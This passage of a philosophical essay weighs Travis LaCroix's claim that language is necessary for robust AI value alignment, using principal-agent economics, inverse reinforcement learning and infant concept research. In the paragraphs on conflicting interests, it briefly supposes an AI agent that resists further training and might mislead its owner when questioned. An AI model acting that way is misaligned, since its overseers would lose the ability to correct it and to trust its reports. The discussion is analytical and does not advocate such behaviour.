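He adds that more complex missing information requires a richer means of communication, and concludes that complex cases need language.

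LaCroix doesn't say that an agent needs language to have concepts, so evidence of wordless concepts would not refute him. He also accepts that simple signals can align simple values, so a robot arm that learns from a push is not a counterexample. He claims only that language is necessary, not that it is sufficient, so his view is compatible with the fact that people who share a language often disagree about what to do.

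#### Whether an AI is like an employee

*Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026) reviews the 2025 book in which LaCroix develops this approach. Nyrup agrees that the idea of delegation helps in thinking about badly specified objectives, but doubts that the analogy with human employees extends much further. In the economic problem, the agent usually knows more about its own behaviour and abilities than the principal does. An AI system may have no access to this information, or may be unable to use it as a person would.

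The analogy also obscures who lacks the information. Someone who wants a door blocked and can't get the idea across is like an employer who knows something that the employee needs. None of the three kinds of unequal information that LaCroix takes from economics fits this case. A job applicant knows more about their own skills than the employer, an insured person can take risks that the insurer doesn't see, and sometimes both parties know what happened but no outsider can verify it.

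One of LaCroix's examples does show that a lack of information can cause failure without any conflict of interest. The principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both get paid if the guess is right. They have identical interests but will usually fail because the agent doesn't know the number. The example doesn't show that they need language, since the principal could hold up some fingers. For a number like 4,817, they would need something better, such as written digits, which can represent any number by combining a few symbols. This supports LaCroix's view that complex messages need a system of combinable parts, but the system can be much simpler than English.

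#### Whether conflict comes down to information

The second premise rests on a result that LaCroix takes from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort. If the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal wants, even if their aims conflict. LaCroix infers that conflicting aims are not enough to create the problem. He acknowledges that this can be proved only within an economic model, which may not fit the real world.

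The model assumes that the principal can offer a large enough reward or penalty. Suppose an agent gains 5 units of satisfaction from leaving a box beside a door, but its owner wants the box in the doorway. If the owner can offer up to 6 units, a contract solves the problem. If the owner can offer only 4, the agent will leave the box where it is. Even if each knows everything about the other, their interests still conflict, and more communication would not change that.

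LaCroix's assumption is fairly reasonable for an agent still in training. The designer sets the whole reward and can change the network, so a designer who knew exactly what the agent had learned could often correct it. The assumption is much less reasonable for an agent that could resist further training. LaCroix's definition seems to allow for this case, since under it alignment problems can arise when objectives are misaligned *or* when information is unequal. That is hard to reconcile with his later statement that unequal information is necessary and sufficient.

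Language is also less informative when the speaker's interests conflict with the listener's. Applicants who want a job may exaggerate their skills, so employers ask for references and set tests. If an agent had aims of its own, its owner might likewise learn more by probing its network or watching the agent in a room with a window than by asking it a question.

#### Whether only language carries enough

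LaCroix considers one way to convey values without words, inverse reinforcement learning, and raises several objections. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, the method wrongly assumes that people act optimally, and watching someone is much slower than asking what they prefer. He adds that an agent can't learn people's values once in advance, because those values change.

The point about speed is convincing, but it shows only that language is useful. Researchers can also relax the assumption that people act optimally. Rane and colleagues did so in the maze experiment by allowing for people who overlook notches, and their model used no words.

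The ambiguity objection also applies to language. LaCroix compares the ambiguity of behaviour to the rule-following problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke discussed, which philosophers usually raise about the meanings of words and symbols. Rane and colleagues use a similar argument from W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and anything the speaker does will fit all three. People manage in practice because they already have similar concepts and can check their understanding by talking further.

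A person can check without words too. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes alignment as a repeated, two-way process for which a single mechanism is unlikely to be enough. An agent that can't speak could put a barrel in the doorway and wait for a reaction before continuing. Rane and colleagues point out that people also coordinate through imitation and joint action, and cite a study in which a measure of how closely people coordinated predicted how well they solved a problem together.

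LaCroix also argues from the history of AI. Early programs followed hand-written rules and failed because the rules were too rigid. Modern systems learn their behaviour, but people still write the objective by hand, and he expects hand-written objectives to fail for the same reason unless language makes them flexible. He seems right about the problem, but language isn't the only way to make an objective flexible. A goal-conditioned agent can take a new objective at any time as a picture, and an agent that learns a reward from a person's comparisons can revise it when that person's choices change.

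### What "robust" adds

Much of the argument depends on what "robust" means. If robust alignment means that an agent keeps pursuing the right objective in unfamiliar situations, then language isn't always necessary. Regret-based training kept small agents pursuing the right objective in levels that were extremely rare in training, without anyone explaining the objective to them. LaCroix could reply that fetching cheese is a simple objective. In that case "robust" refers to the complexity of what the person wants, and LaCroix would need to explain why complex objectives should require words.

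Suppose a person wants a door blocked only under certain conditions, such as when it is dark, nobody is home and there is no fire. If there are ten possible conditions, each either required or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. The person could start with a scene where all ten conditions hold and show that blocking is right. The agent could then change one condition at a time and see whether blocking is still right. These eleven scenes would be enough to identify the rule.

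This works only because the agent already has the ten concepts and expects a rule of this form. If any set of the 1,024 combinations could be right, the person would have to judge every one of them. Exceptions to exceptions would also quickly increase the number of scenes needed. Some scenes, such as a fire, are hard to stage because they are dangerous, though a film or simulation might help. With a sentence, the person can state the whole rule in a few seconds and mention things that are absent, dangerous or years away.

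LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is therefore much easier to accept than his main one. It also has some experimental support. People playing Colas and colleagues' video games needed fewer attempts when they had advice from another player, although wrong advice could mislead them.

His main claim is most plausible for objectives that involve permission, promises or rights. People often give permission by saying something, and it is difficult to imagine a promise without any kind of language. An agent asked to admit only people who have permission may need language both to understand what permission is and to find out who has it. For such objectives, an agent may need the same things to have a concept as it needs to agree with a person about it. That isn't true of blocking or reaching a place, which infants seem to understand in some form before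 they can hold a conversation.

The infant evidence also counts against LaCroix's broader claim that people can understand one another's intentions precisely because they can communicate linguistically. Infants of 6 months already expect a hand to reach for the same toy after the toy has moved. LaCroix cites studies that link children's language with their understanding of other minds. These studies fit the evidence from Nicaraguan signers that language matters for understanding beliefs, but they are weaker evidence about goals.

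### Words for concepts the learner lacks

Even if two parties share a language, a word helps only if the learner connects it with roughly the right thing. Rane and colleagues describe young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and think the tall glass contains more. If an adult tells them that everyone should get the same amount, they know the words but may still disagree with the adult about what is fair. Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that had learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf".

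To the agent without a concept of blocking, the instruction "keep the door blocked" would at first be just a sound. If it heard "blocked" in the usual, barrel and window scenes but not in the gap scene, it would get the same evidence that the person's approval and disapproval gave it. It would be no closer to knowing what was meant if it considered only the box and the intruder.

Words could help over time by linking experiences that the learner would otherwise keep separate. If people call a doorway, a drain and a road "blocked", the learner has a reason to look for something the three share, and it can combine evidence from many speakers and tasks. Number words play a similar role in Carey's account of counting, but children still have to work out what the words mean.

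Machines can learn words and what they refer to in either order. DECSTR practised stacking blocks and learned sentences afterwards, while an agent trained directly on the sentences never learned to stack, which suggests that learning the skill first can help. Rane and colleagues describe the opposite order in Imagen, a system that generates pictures from text. It began with a network already trained on text and then learned which images go with that network's representations of words. They compare this to Carey's placeholders, except that Imagen's words were not empty to begin with.

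LaCroix thinks language models don't yet provide the kind of communication he has in mind. Citing work from 2024 and earlier, he says they produce plausible sequences of words without understanding, and readers supply the meaning. He also allows that a purely functional understanding, meaning competent use of language regardless of what happens inside the system, might be enough for some alignment problems, which makes his view easier to test. GPT-6 Astra's success in 2026 at finding the goals of unfamiliar games is hard to explain if the model handles only the form of words, though it doesn't show that the model's concepts match ours.

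Rane and colleagues want a higher standard of proof for an AI than for another person, because we can't assume that an AI has had experiences like ours or has a body like ours. A language model that correctly defines "blocked" has passed a fairly easy test, since it has read many definitions. A better test would be to put the model in charge of the door, offer it a glass panel and a dark curtain, and see which it uses.
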